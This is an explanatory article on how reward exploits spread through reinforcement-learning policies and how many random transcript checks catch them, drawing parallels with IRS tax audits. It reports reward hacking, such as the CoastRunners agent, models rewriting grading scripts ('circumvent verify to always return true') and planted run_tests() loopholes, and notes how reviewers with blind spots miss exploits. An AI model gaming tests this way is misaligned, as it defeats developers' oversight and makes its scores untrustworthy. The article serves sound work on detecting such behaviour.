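# How reward exploits spread through an AI policy, and how many random checks it takes to find them

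## Reward exploits, policies and the arithmetic of random checks

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program attempts a task, an automatic score measures the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. AI developers use it to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Scores have flaws, which limit how well the method works. A model that has to make a set of software tests pass can sometimes do so by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as taking advantage of flaws in the scoring to earn a high reward without doing the real task. A reward exploit is a particular trick for doing this.

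To find out whether a model has picked up such a trick, a developer has to look at what the model did. Training can generate millions of attempts, far more than anyone will read, so a reviewer reads a random sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. The rarer the trick, the more attempts the reviewer has to read. A single trained model tends to repeat one trick over many attempts, whereas people who cheat, such as tax evaders, use many different methods. Does that repetition make exploits easier to find by sampling, and which exploits stay hidden anyway?

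### How a reward becomes a habit

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. For a language model in training, the environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use and the automatic scoring. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode (also called a rollout or a run) is one attempt, from the prompt to the final score, and its transcript is the record that a reviewer can read afterwards. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in which situation. Most policies of interest assign a probability to every possible action, and the agent draws its next action at random from those probabilities.

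In a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "policy" and "model" interchangeably. The situation is the text so far, the possible actions are the words or word fragments that could come next, and the model outputs a probability for each of them. A developer may run thousands of copies at once, but they all have the same policy, so each episode is a sample of the same tendencies.

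Training changes those tendencies. REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this type, runs an episode, adds up the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions just taken more probable, in proportion to the total reward. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the net effect is that actions that lead to high returns become more probable and actions that lead to low returns become less probable. The calculation doesn't depend on why the reward was high, so if repairing a program and deleting the failing test both score 1, both get the same weight.

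A toy calculation shows how quickly an exploit can spread. Suppose a model works honestly in 99% of episodes and succeeds in 30% of those, while in the other 1% it uses an exploit that always scores. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, which is much cruder than any real update. Over four rounds, the exploit's share grows from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and then 55%. Growth in real training is much less regular, but the exploit's share still tends upward whenever it earns more reward than honest work and the model tries it at least occasionally.

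OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known early example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, the points for targets had changed the optimal policy. Circling was the best way to score points, so more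 training on the same score would not have moved the agent back towards finishing the race.

Once a policy has settled on circling, watching one episode is enough to catch this exploit. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes might have prevented it. Exploits that appear in only one episode in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, are harder to catch.

### The chance of at least one hit

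Let p stand for the exploit's prevalence, the share of all episodes in which it occurs. If a reviewer picks one episode at random, the chance that it does not contain the exploit is 1 − p. If the reviewer picks n episodes independently, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one hit is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A sample of n episodes has a 95% chance of a hit when the chance of missing, (1 − p)^n, is 0.05. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very close to −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so the sample needed is about 3/p episodes.

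| Prevalence of the exploit | Episodes for a 95% chance of a hit | The shortcut 3/p | Episodes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |

The same numbers appear in other work that uses sampling. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 test prompts to detect a harmful behaviour with a rate of 1%. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste, whose planners needed 29 random samples from 5,000 animals to detect the disease at a prevalence of 10%.

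The number of random checks needed depends more on how rare an exploit is than on how confident we want to be of finding it. Raising the chance of a hit from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more episodes, while a drop in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% means checking ten times as many. An exploit therefore gets easier to find as training spreads it. The one in the toy calculation would take 299 checks to find at the start and 4 after the fourth round, but by then it would also be doing the most damage to the training.

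### The number checked and the share checked

The formula does not include the total number of episodes. Many people find this hard to believe, and legislators have drafted election audit rules as if the total mattered. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) responded to American bills that would have required officials to recount by hand a fixed share of precincts, between 2% and 10%. In their example, 8% of precincts have miscounts. A random audit of 60 precincts then has at least a 99% chance of including a bad one, whatever the size of the jurisdiction. An audit of 10% of precincts has less than a 60% chance where there are 100 precincts, because it examines only ten. Where there are 1,000, it examines a hundred and does little better than the audit of 60.

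The simple formula slightly overstates the chance of missing every bad precinct, because auditors do not examine the same precinct twice and each good one they remove raises the share of bad ones among the rest. With 100 bad precincts out of 500, the exact chance that 20 draws miss them all is 1.05%, as McCarthy and colleagues calculate, while the simple formula gives 1.15%. The error is on the cautious side, and with a million episodes it is too small to matter.

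For AI training, this means that a developer who reports reading 1% of transcripts has told outsiders almost nothing about the chance of catching an exploit unless they also know how many transcripts that was. A reviewer who reads 299 random episodes has at least a 95% chance of encountering an exploit that appears in 1% of episodes, whether those 299 are 30% of a thousand episodes or 0.03% of a million.

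The share of episodes checked matters only for finding one particular episode. If an exploit occurs exactly once in a million episodes, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. If the policy repeats the exploit in 1,000 of the million episodes, the same 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding it at least once. If it repeats the exploit in 10,000 episodes, the chance rises to 95%.

The chance that 300 random checks find a bad episode depends on how many of the million episodes are bad, not on whether they share an exploit. If 10,000 were bad and each used a different exploit, the checks would still have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. But the reviewer would find only about three exploits and miss the other 9,997. If all 10,000 used the same exploit, the developer could use a single hit to search the other transcripts for it and repair the scoring that rewarded it. Repetition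 also makes a given exploit common enough for random checks to find.

### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers often find no exploits, and the same formula then gives an upper limit on prevalence. If 300 random episodes contain no exploit, a prevalence of 1% or more is implausible, because it would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. In general, finding no exploits in n random checks puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the prevalence, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

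Medicine has relied on the rule of three for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations to read "none in n patients" as a maximum risk of 3/n, provided n is more than 30. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial has found no case of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which adds that it also works for subgroups. Reviewers of AI transcripts need the subgroup calculation too. If only 50 of 300 clean episodes involved database tasks, the upper limit on the exploit rate is 6% for database tasks, compared with 1% for the whole sample.

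An upper limit of 1% still allows for nearly 10,000 exploited episodes in a million. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection match a description. When a sample contains no matches, the system reports an upper limit, because an interval from zero to zero would imply more certainty than the sample supports. It uses 90% confidence, which lowers the 3 in the rule to about 2.3. Calculating an upper limit also requires the sample size, which published results sometimes omit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of developers' published evaluations, points out that a reported 0% with no denominator and no rounding convention does not even establish that the count was zero.

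The 95% describes the method. A reviewer who applies the rule will be wrong at most about one time in twenty when the prevalence is above the limit. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this policy's prevalence is below 1%, since that also depends on how likely exploits seemed beforehand. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two rates. A run of 520 clean trials is about 14 times less likely if the true rate is 1% than if it is 0.5%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. The same result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, which should barely change a reader's belief. For a sample of fixed size, a clean result is weaker evidence when the behaviour is rarer.

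### Reviewers who miss some exploits

So far the reviewer has recognised every exploit in front of them. Real reviewers, human or automatic, do not. Let s be the sensitivity, the chance that the reviewer flags an exploit that is present. An episode then produces a detection only if it contains the exploit and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability s times p. Replacing p with sp gives the corrected formula:

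1 − (1 − sp)^n

Verma, Verkuijl and colleagues (2026) use the same expression in *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test* to work out how good a cheap field test for genetically modified mosquitoes has to be. If 5% of the mosquitoes in an area carry the modification and a team can catch 100, a test that recognises only 60% of carriers still gives a 95% chance of at least one positive. A test that recognises 90% raises the chance to 99%. The weaker test is good enough because the team can test many mosquitoes.

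The shortcuts change in the same way: the sample needed becomes about 3/(sp), and the limit after a clean sample becomes about 3/(sn). For an exploit with a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% needs 373 episodes instead of 299, and one with a sensitivity of 50% needs 598. Halving the sensitivity doubles the reading. That is a modest price next to the price of rarity, and it favours a fast reviewer who misses some exploits over a slow one who misses few, as long as the fast one gets through enough extra episodes. (False alarms, where the reviewer flags an innocent episode, are a separate cost.)

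### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic is certain, but its application to a real pile of transcripts rests on three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The reviewer must choose episodes at random, so that every episode has the same chance of selection. Reading the first 300 episodes of a training run does not qualify, because the policy changes during training and an exploit may become common only later. Reading the 300 most suspicious-looking episodes does not qualify either. Finding no exploits in hand-picked episodes gives no 3/n limit on the rest. Suspicion is still a good reason to read a transcript in addition to the random sample. McCarthy and colleagues strongly recommend that officials be able to supplement the random sample in an election audit with odd-looking precincts.

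The episodes must also be independent draws. Random selection from the whole pile takes care of this for statements about that pile, however alike the episodes in it may be. Trouble starts when the reviewer takes a shortcut, picking a few tasks and then reading many episodes of each. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the difficulty with herds. Cows from one herd resemble each other, so ten cows from one herd carry less information than ten cows from ten herds. The standard correction divides the sample size by a "design effect",

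D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Suppose a reviewer reads ten episodes from each of 30 tasks. With ρ at 0.2, D is 2.8, the 300 episodes are worth about 107, and the limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to 2.8%. With ρ at 1 they are worth 30, one per task.

Stevenson reports that values above 0.4 are uncommon in animal and human health. Reward exploits may well be more clustered than that, because a loophole usually belongs to a particular task. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of exploits, started with 1,860 tasks, instructed agents to look for ways around the scoring, and confirmed 331 tasks as hackable.

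The same problem can go unnoticed in figures from developers' own reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* traces one OpenAI result to repeated runs of a single task and warns against treating such runs as independent trials.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to recognise the exploit. Language models now do much of this reviewing and are fairly good at it. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, two general-purpose models were right more than 93% of the time. But the four strongest models were between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use than on the other open-ended sources. These figures are not sensitivities, because accuracy counts both missed exploits and false alarms as errors. They do suggest that sensitivity measured on short, simple transcripts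 will overestimate sensitivity on long ones.

The corrected formula assumes that misses are independent, so a reviewer who overlooks the exploit in one transcript may still catch it in the next. That is reasonable for a tired human or a noisy test, but less reliable when a policy repeats the same exploit. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% because it recognises four kinds of exploit out of five and never recognises the fifth. That figure is a fair summary for a varied mix of exploits, but if a single policy always uses the fifth kind, the reviewer's sensitivity is zero and checking 30,000 transcripts will reveal no more than checking 300.

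## Tax audits: catching many different evaders

Tax authorities sampled for hidden cheating long before AI developers did. In fiscal year 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns. That year it closed 497,621 audits of all kinds and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to *Compliance presence*, the enforcement chapter of its annual Data Book.

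The shortfall is much larger. Americans voluntarily paid about 85% of the federal tax they owed on time in 2014–2016, and the IRS projects that the remainder came to $688 billion for 2021. Both figures appear in *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The shortfall includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, because the IRS lacks the data to separate the two.

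### Random audits and targeted audits

The IRS chooses returns to audit in two ways. Its National Research Program sorts all individual returns into groups by income, self-employment and claims for tax credits, then picks returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line. All other audits are operational audits, which are meant to collect money. They focus on returns that look wrong and usually cover a few issues in each.

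The IRS uses the results of its random audits to help choose which other returns to audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how it fits a scoring formula, the Discriminant Function, to these results. The formula predicts how likely an audit is to produce a large correction, and returns with high scores are more likely to get an operational audit. The IRS does not fit the formula to the results of operational audits. A formula fitted only to returns that already looked suspicious would be little help in finding evasion nobody suspected. Random results also go out of date. In 2003 the GAO pointed out that the IRS's last compliance study of this kind had used returns for 1988, and that the IRS needed newer data to direct its audits at problem returns.

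The random audit sample has since shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007–2014, and then to 4,000 for 2021, GAO reports. A simple random sample of 4,000 still has at least a 95% chance of including any given form of evasion that appears in 0.075% or more of returns, which would be about 120,000 taxpayers at the minimum.

Overall audit rates are low and falling. By the end of fiscal 2025, the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015–2023, according to Data Book figures quoted by Big Ideas for Small Business. Two years earlier, the rates for 2013–2021 were 0.44% and 0.74%, according to the IRS (2024). These figures somewhat understate the final rates, because auditors could still open the most recent returns in each range. Audit rates rise steeply with income. For tax year 2021, the latest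 year now closed to new audits, the IRS examined 0.9% of people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million, 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million, and 6.6% of those with more than $10 million.

Audits are likely to fall further. The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026).

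### Finding evasion and discouraging it

Audits can both uncover tax evasion and deter it. Finding an evasion method depends on how many returns the auditors check, while deterrence depends on the audit rate, which is each taxpayer's chance of being audited. The 4,000 random audits are enough to find common methods, but they give each taxpayer a chance of only about 1 in 40,000, which is too low to deter evasion.

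Economists usually model evasion as a gamble. If a is the chance of an audit, f is the fine as a fraction of the unpaid tax, and every audit finds the evasion, the expected gain from evading one dollar is

1 − a(1 + f)

With an audit rate of 0.36% and a fine of 20%, the average gain is 99.6 cents per dollar of tax evaded. Evasion would lose money on average only if the audit rate were above 83%. Real people also dislike risk and fear prosecution, which the formula doesn't include, but the actual audit rate is so far below 83% that audits can't be the main reason most people pay.

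A better explanation is that employers and banks report much of what people earn to the IRS. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) cites IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 63% of income with little or no outside reporting. Computers compare these reports with tax returns, and the IRS closed 987,460 mismatch cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits.

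It is hard to measure how much deterrence the audits add. IBJ's *IRS lost 31% of tax auditors in DOGE downsizing, watchdog finds* quotes a Yale Budget Lab forecast that laying off about 18,000 IRS employees would cost a net $159 billion over ten years, or as much as $1.6 trillion if many more people stopped complying.

Reviewing a policy's transcripts during training changes its behavior only if the results feed back into its score, in which case the arithmetic resembles the taxpayer's. In the earlier toy calculation, the exploit always scored 1 and honest work scored 0.3 on average. If reviewers reset the score to 0 whenever they catch the exploit, it still scores higher on average than honest work unless they catch it in at least 70% of the episodes that use it. A score of −9 instead lowers the threshold to 7%, which still means about 70,000 reviews in a million episodes. Finding the exploit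 once and repairing the scoring takes far fewer reviews, provided that one find is enough to identify the problem.

### What the first find removes

Suppose 10% of a million tax returns involve evasion, and 10% of a million training episodes contain an exploit. In either set, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case.

Suppose the policy has one exploit, while taxpayers use 100 equally common methods of evasion. The first bad episode found reveals the exploit behind all 100,000 bad episodes, but the first evasive return found reveals a method used in only 1,000 returns. The 29 checks will turn up about three evasive returns on average, nearly always with different methods, so auditors will discover roughly three of the 100 methods. For a 95% chance of finding a particular method, used in 0.1% of returns, they need 2,995 checks, and for the same chance of finding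 all 100, they need about 7,600.

The first detection costs the same in both populations, but it removes a hundred times as much when there is only one exploit. Mixtures fall in between. If q is one method's share of all the bad cases, a random find has probability q of belonging to that method, and exposing the method removes that same share q. The average share that the first find removes is therefore the sum of the squares:

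q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

| Methods behind the bad 10% | Checks for a first find | Average share of bad cases the first find exposes | Checks to find a named method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit | 29 | 100% | 29 |
| One method with half the cases, 99 others sharing the rest | 29 | 25% | 59 for the main one, about 5,930 for any other |
| 100 equally common methods | 29 | 1% | 2,995 |

All of this assumes that investigators who know a method can find the other people or episodes that use it. That is often realistic for AI transcripts, because the developer can search the stored transcripts. For tax returns, it depends heavily on the method.

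### Shelters that spread by copying

Human evasion is less varied than the 100-method example suggests. Guyton and colleagues calculate that about half of the unreported income that random audits detected in 2006–2013 belonged to sole proprietors (people who run a business in their own name), an estimated 60% of whom under-reported their income. Many of them presumably did so in much the same way, by leaving out some of their takings. This repetition makes the evasion easy to find but does little to help remove it. Catching one plumber who hides cash payments does not help an auditor identify the next, because the missing cash leaves no distinctive mark on the return.

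Tax shelters are different, because somebody sells them. The best-known case is Son of BOSS (BOSS stands for "bond and option sales strategy"), which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reviews in *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006). The shelter was for people who had made a large gain, typically by selling a business. It passed financial products through partnerships and similar entities to create a paper loss, with no real money at risk, and the investor subtracted that loss from the gain. A network of law firms, accounting firms and investment banks marketed it in the late 1990s and 2000, according to Accounting Today's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004). The IRS estimated the unpaid tax at more than $6 billion.

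Son of BOSS was hard to find even though its hundreds of copies were nearly identical. Investors reported the losses in different places on their returns, some as lower sales, some as higher costs and some as lower capital gains. The IRS normally screened returns one at a time, and TIGTA explains that partnerships in particular made the shelter very hard to detect that way.

Random sampling would also have needed many audits to find the shelter. By March 2005 the IRS had settled with 1,039 investors and identified another 670 who had not settled. That is 1,709 investors among 162.8 million returns, or about one in 95,000, so a simple random sample would need about 285,000 audits for a 95% chance of including one. Sampling only the top 1% of incomes would cut that to about 2,850 if all the investors were in that group. But the shelter reduced investors' reported income, and among 41 investors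 whose files TIGTA examined, reported gross income ranged from almost nothing to $63.7 million.

The IRS got its first leads from irregularities in examinations and from a confidential informant. The copying then helped it find more evaders, because promoters had lists of the customers they had sold shelters to. The IRS investigated 36 promoters to obtain these lists, which, together with other checks, produced thousands of names of potential investors. The Los Angeles Times' *IRS Offers Amnesty to Users of Complicated Tax Shelter* reports that an earlier disclosure programme gave the IRS about 20,000 leads on 479 promoters, whom the agency then ordered to hand over their investor lists. With hundreds of promoters and many customers for each, evasion by tax shelter looks more like the middle row of the table than the bottom one.

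When the IRS identifies a type of transaction as tax avoidance, it can also publish a notice making it a "listed transaction", a label that covers any transaction that is the same or substantially similar. Including similar transactions matters because promoters adapt. In December 1999 the IRS issued a notice against an earlier shelter called BOSS, and according to IRS officials, Son of BOSS emerged as a way around it. A developer who blocks one exact exploit runs the same risk if training then rewards a slight variation.

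The IRS was slow to collect the money even after it knew the investors' names. It declared the shelter abusive in August 2000 but did not offer a settlement until May 2004. TIGTA found that the usual three-year limit for assessing extra tax was too short to deal with every investor the IRS had identified. Under the IRS's *Son of Boss Settlement Initiative*, investors had to give up all the claimed losses. They also had to pay a penalty of 10% or 20% unless they had already come forward under an earlier offer. More than 1,200 investors qualified and paid over $3.7 billion in tax, interest and penalties, according to the IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative*.

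Later shelters spread in the same way. Guyton and colleagues count 12,874 business owners who disclosed "micro-captive" insurance, in which a firm pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that the firm's owner controls. They also count 26,117 people linked to syndicated conservation easements, in which investors jointly give up the right to develop a piece of land and claim a charitable deduction. In 2018 the average deduction was 4.9 times what the investors put in. Both counts come from forms that the IRS required after it identified the schemes, and they include some arrangements that may be legal. Participation was most common among people with the very highest incomes.

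### Evasion that random audits miss

Random audits detect very little evasion among the highest earners. Guyton and colleagues pooled random US audits for 2006–2013, which covered 105,167 taxpayers, 12,003 of them in the top 1%. Auditors found that taxpayers overall had failed to report 4.0% of their true income, but the figure for the top 0.01% was only 0.6%.

Operational audits found more evasion in the top 0.01% than the random audits implied. They covered about 17% of the group each year and recommended $967 million a year in additional tax, so even if everyone else in the group was honest, the group evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits implied less than 0.05%. The random-audit estimate is imprecise because the group is small. Still, if operational audits had caught half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have implied twice the operational total, and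 Guyton and colleagues can rule that out with high confidence.

A crackdown on offshore accounts that began in 2008 also made it possible to test the auditors directly. Tens of thousands of Americans disclosed accounts they had hidden, and some of them had already been through a random audit. Auditors had specifically examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later joined a disclosure programme and flagged fewer than five, so their sensitivity was about 4% or less. This is probably an underestimate, since anyone the auditors did catch had no reason to come forward later. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

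If 7% of this group are offshore evaders, an auditor who recognises them all needs 42 random audits for a 95% chance of finding one. If the auditor recognises only 4% of them, the number rises to about 1,070. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. The auditors all relied on the return, the taxpayer's own records and third-party reports, which foreign banks did not have to send until 2014.

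Private businesses hid even more. Partnerships and S corporations, a common type of private company, pay no corporate income tax. Instead, their owners report the profits on their personal returns. Auditors examining an owner's return usually checked that the figure matched the one the business had supplied, but rarely opened the business's own books, so the random audits found only 4.6% of this income unreported. When the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left out 19.5% of their net income. The highest earners get almost half of their income through such businesses.

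To account for what its auditors miss, the IRS raises its estimate of unpaid tax from individual under-reporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to GAO. This implies that auditors find about 52% of the unpaid tax. The method compares auditors and treats the shortfall of those who find less as evasion they missed, so it can't detect evasion that all of them miss. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's ordinary examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. GAO points out that if the ordinary examiners usually miss an issue, the corrected estimate leaves it out too.

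Guyton and colleagues estimate that offshore accounts and private businesses add 11% to 29% to total unreported income. The top 1% account for 11.4% of the unreported income found in random audits, and including this additional income raises their share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about how much wealth people hid and where. The researchers think the audits missed this income because of the procedures used at the time, and that random auditing need not miss it.

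They also suggest why the best-hidden evasion is found among the richest taxpayers. Concealment has a fixed cost, such as fees for lawyers and shell companies, but its benefit grows with the amount of tax at stake and the chance of an audit. Someone who evades $1 million in tax, with a 6.6% chance of being audited and having to repay it plus a 20% fine, has an expected loss of $79,200. A $50,000 scheme that almost eliminates that risk is worth buying. For someone who evades $5,000 with a 0.36% chance of an audit, the expected loss is only about $22. Raising the audit rate on the rich therefore pushes some of them towards better concealment rather than honesty. Penalising exploits in training could have a similar effect, because it lowers the reward only for exploits that reviewers can recognise.

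### Recovering money while measuring evasion

Many random audits examine honest people, while targeted audits recover more money but give a distorted picture of everyone else. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They took the random audits for 2006–2014, whose outcomes were already known, and had computer programs choose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. The programs learned each year's outcomes only after a delay, as the IRS does. Each program then had to estimate the average correction across the whole pool.

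The simplest targeted strategy, called greedy, predicts the correction for each return and audits the 600 with the highest predictions. The paper's own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, uses the same predictions to sort returns into groups by risk. It then draws at random, more often from the riskier groups, so that every return has a known chance of selection. To estimate the total, it weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten returns and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as a thousand.

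| How the program chose 600 returns a year | Tax recovered | Average error in the estimate | Spread between repeated runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

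Greedy recovered the most money, though the differences between the targeted methods are within the margin of error. Greedy's estimates were consistently wrong by about 16%. Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random selection, and its estimates were right on average. Any single estimate could still be far off, because one surprising result from a low-risk group is weighted very heavily.

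A reviewer of AI transcripts could read suspicious episodes more often and use the same weighting to estimate how common exploits are across all episodes. This works as long as every episode has some chance of being selected and the reviewer records that chance.

The IRS has moved in a similar direction. For 2021, it used AI models to pick two sets of returns. It picked 1,500 at random from across the population, using groups designed to capture new kinds of evasion, and another 2,500 that seemed likely to produce large corrections. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had dropped its old sampling method without a plan for evaluating the new one.

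Neither the experiment nor the new design solves the problem of evasion that auditors cannot see. Henderson and colleagues treated the results of past random audits as the truth. If the auditors missed a taxpayer's Swiss account, the data show that taxpayer as honest, and a program trained on them will tend not to select similar taxpayers for audit.

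## A planted loophole in hundreds of training runs

Reinforcement learning can spread a single exploit through nearly everything a policy does, sometimes in fewer than a hundred rounds of training. By contrast, each tax evader has to invent, copy or buy a scheme, and most schemes reach only a small share of taxpayers.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described a coding run in which the model could edit both its program and the tests that checked it. According to a summary in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model first learned to rewrite the grading scripts and override the functions that verified its work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes reasoning that an OpenAI model wrote during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

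A verifier that always returns true accepts any program. A model that learns to exploit this on one task can do the same on every other task with the same testing setup, so a few such exploits can cover a large part of a training run.

Several groups have measured how exploits spread by planting a known loophole in the training of small models and counting the cheating at every step. Their spread is hard to measure in a commercial run, because the developer doesn't know in advance which exploits exist and can rarely afford to repeat the run.

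### Two loopholes and 19 million episodes

Deng and colleagues did this 325 times. Their runs contain more than 19.3 million episodes and took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. They trained two small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on almost 1,000 medium and hard programming exercises from LeetCode.

In 305 of the runs, the loophole was a test function that the model could replace. The researchers told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not show it the code. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the scoring program ran that version and accepted the result. In the other 20 runs, the researchers asked for the most minimalist code that passed the examples shown, and the scoring program accepted any code that passed them. A model could get full marks by storing the example answers and returning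 them.

An episode scored 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the loophole check, so a successful cheat earned the same score as a correct solution. Deng and colleagues also ran the real tests separately, which let them label each episode as correct, cheating or neither.

At a typical training step, the model attempted each of 16 problems 16 times, and the training procedure then adjusted the model's parameters once, using all 256 scores. An exploit's onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled episodes contain it.

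### How cheating on one problem spreads to others

Deng and colleagues used the runs to build SimHack, a simulator that predicts the onset of cheating before a training run starts. It represents the model with only three probabilities for each programming problem, rather than billions of parameters. These are the probabilities that the model solves the problem, cheats, or does neither, and they add up to 1. Their starting values come from hundreds of attempts at each problem before training.

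At the start of each simulated step, the simulator draws, say, 16 outcomes from the three probabilities for each problem due at that step. It then calculates a relative score for each outcome by subtracting the average reward for the same problem from the outcome's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation. GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, uses much the same calculation to set how strongly it reinforces each attempt.

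Relative scores reward cheating most on hard problems. If one attempt in 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 compile but fail, the cheat has a relative score of 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the same cheat has a relative score of only 0.9.

The simulator then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it did not draw at this step:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

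The symbol ∝ means the simulator rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, while β can introduce a tendency that was almost absent. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn.

To calculate them, SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers. One describes how strongly the outcomes on this problem affect other problems, and the other describes how strongly this problem responds. Multiplying the first list for problem A by the second list for problem B, item by item, and adding up the products gives the effect of A on B. The simulator scales that effect by the relative scores on A. If cheating on A scores well, the probability of cheating on B can therefore rise even though the model has not attempted B. (The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over several steps.)

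Deng and colleagues estimated how much cheating spreads from one problem to another by fitting these numbers to real runs. The fitted numbers also show which problems spread cheating most. The top one is an exercise about colouring a grid, for which the model wrote code that stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others.

To test the simulator, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the onset for the larger model under eight different training plans, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each plan. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a plan to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5%, so onset varies quite a lot between runs of the same plan. One plan contributed an error of zero to both averages, presumably because its runs never reached onset and received a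 default value. Without that plan, the errors are 13% and 27%.

SimHack needs reference runs in which somebody has already identified the exploit, so it can help a developer choose a safer training plan for a known loophole, but it can't help them find one that nobody has noticed.

### What decides the onset

An exploit would presumably take over sooner if the model already used it more often before training, and the word experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) mostly fit this expectation. A model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the scoring secretly gave extra reward for one word. Each word had its own training run.

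| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
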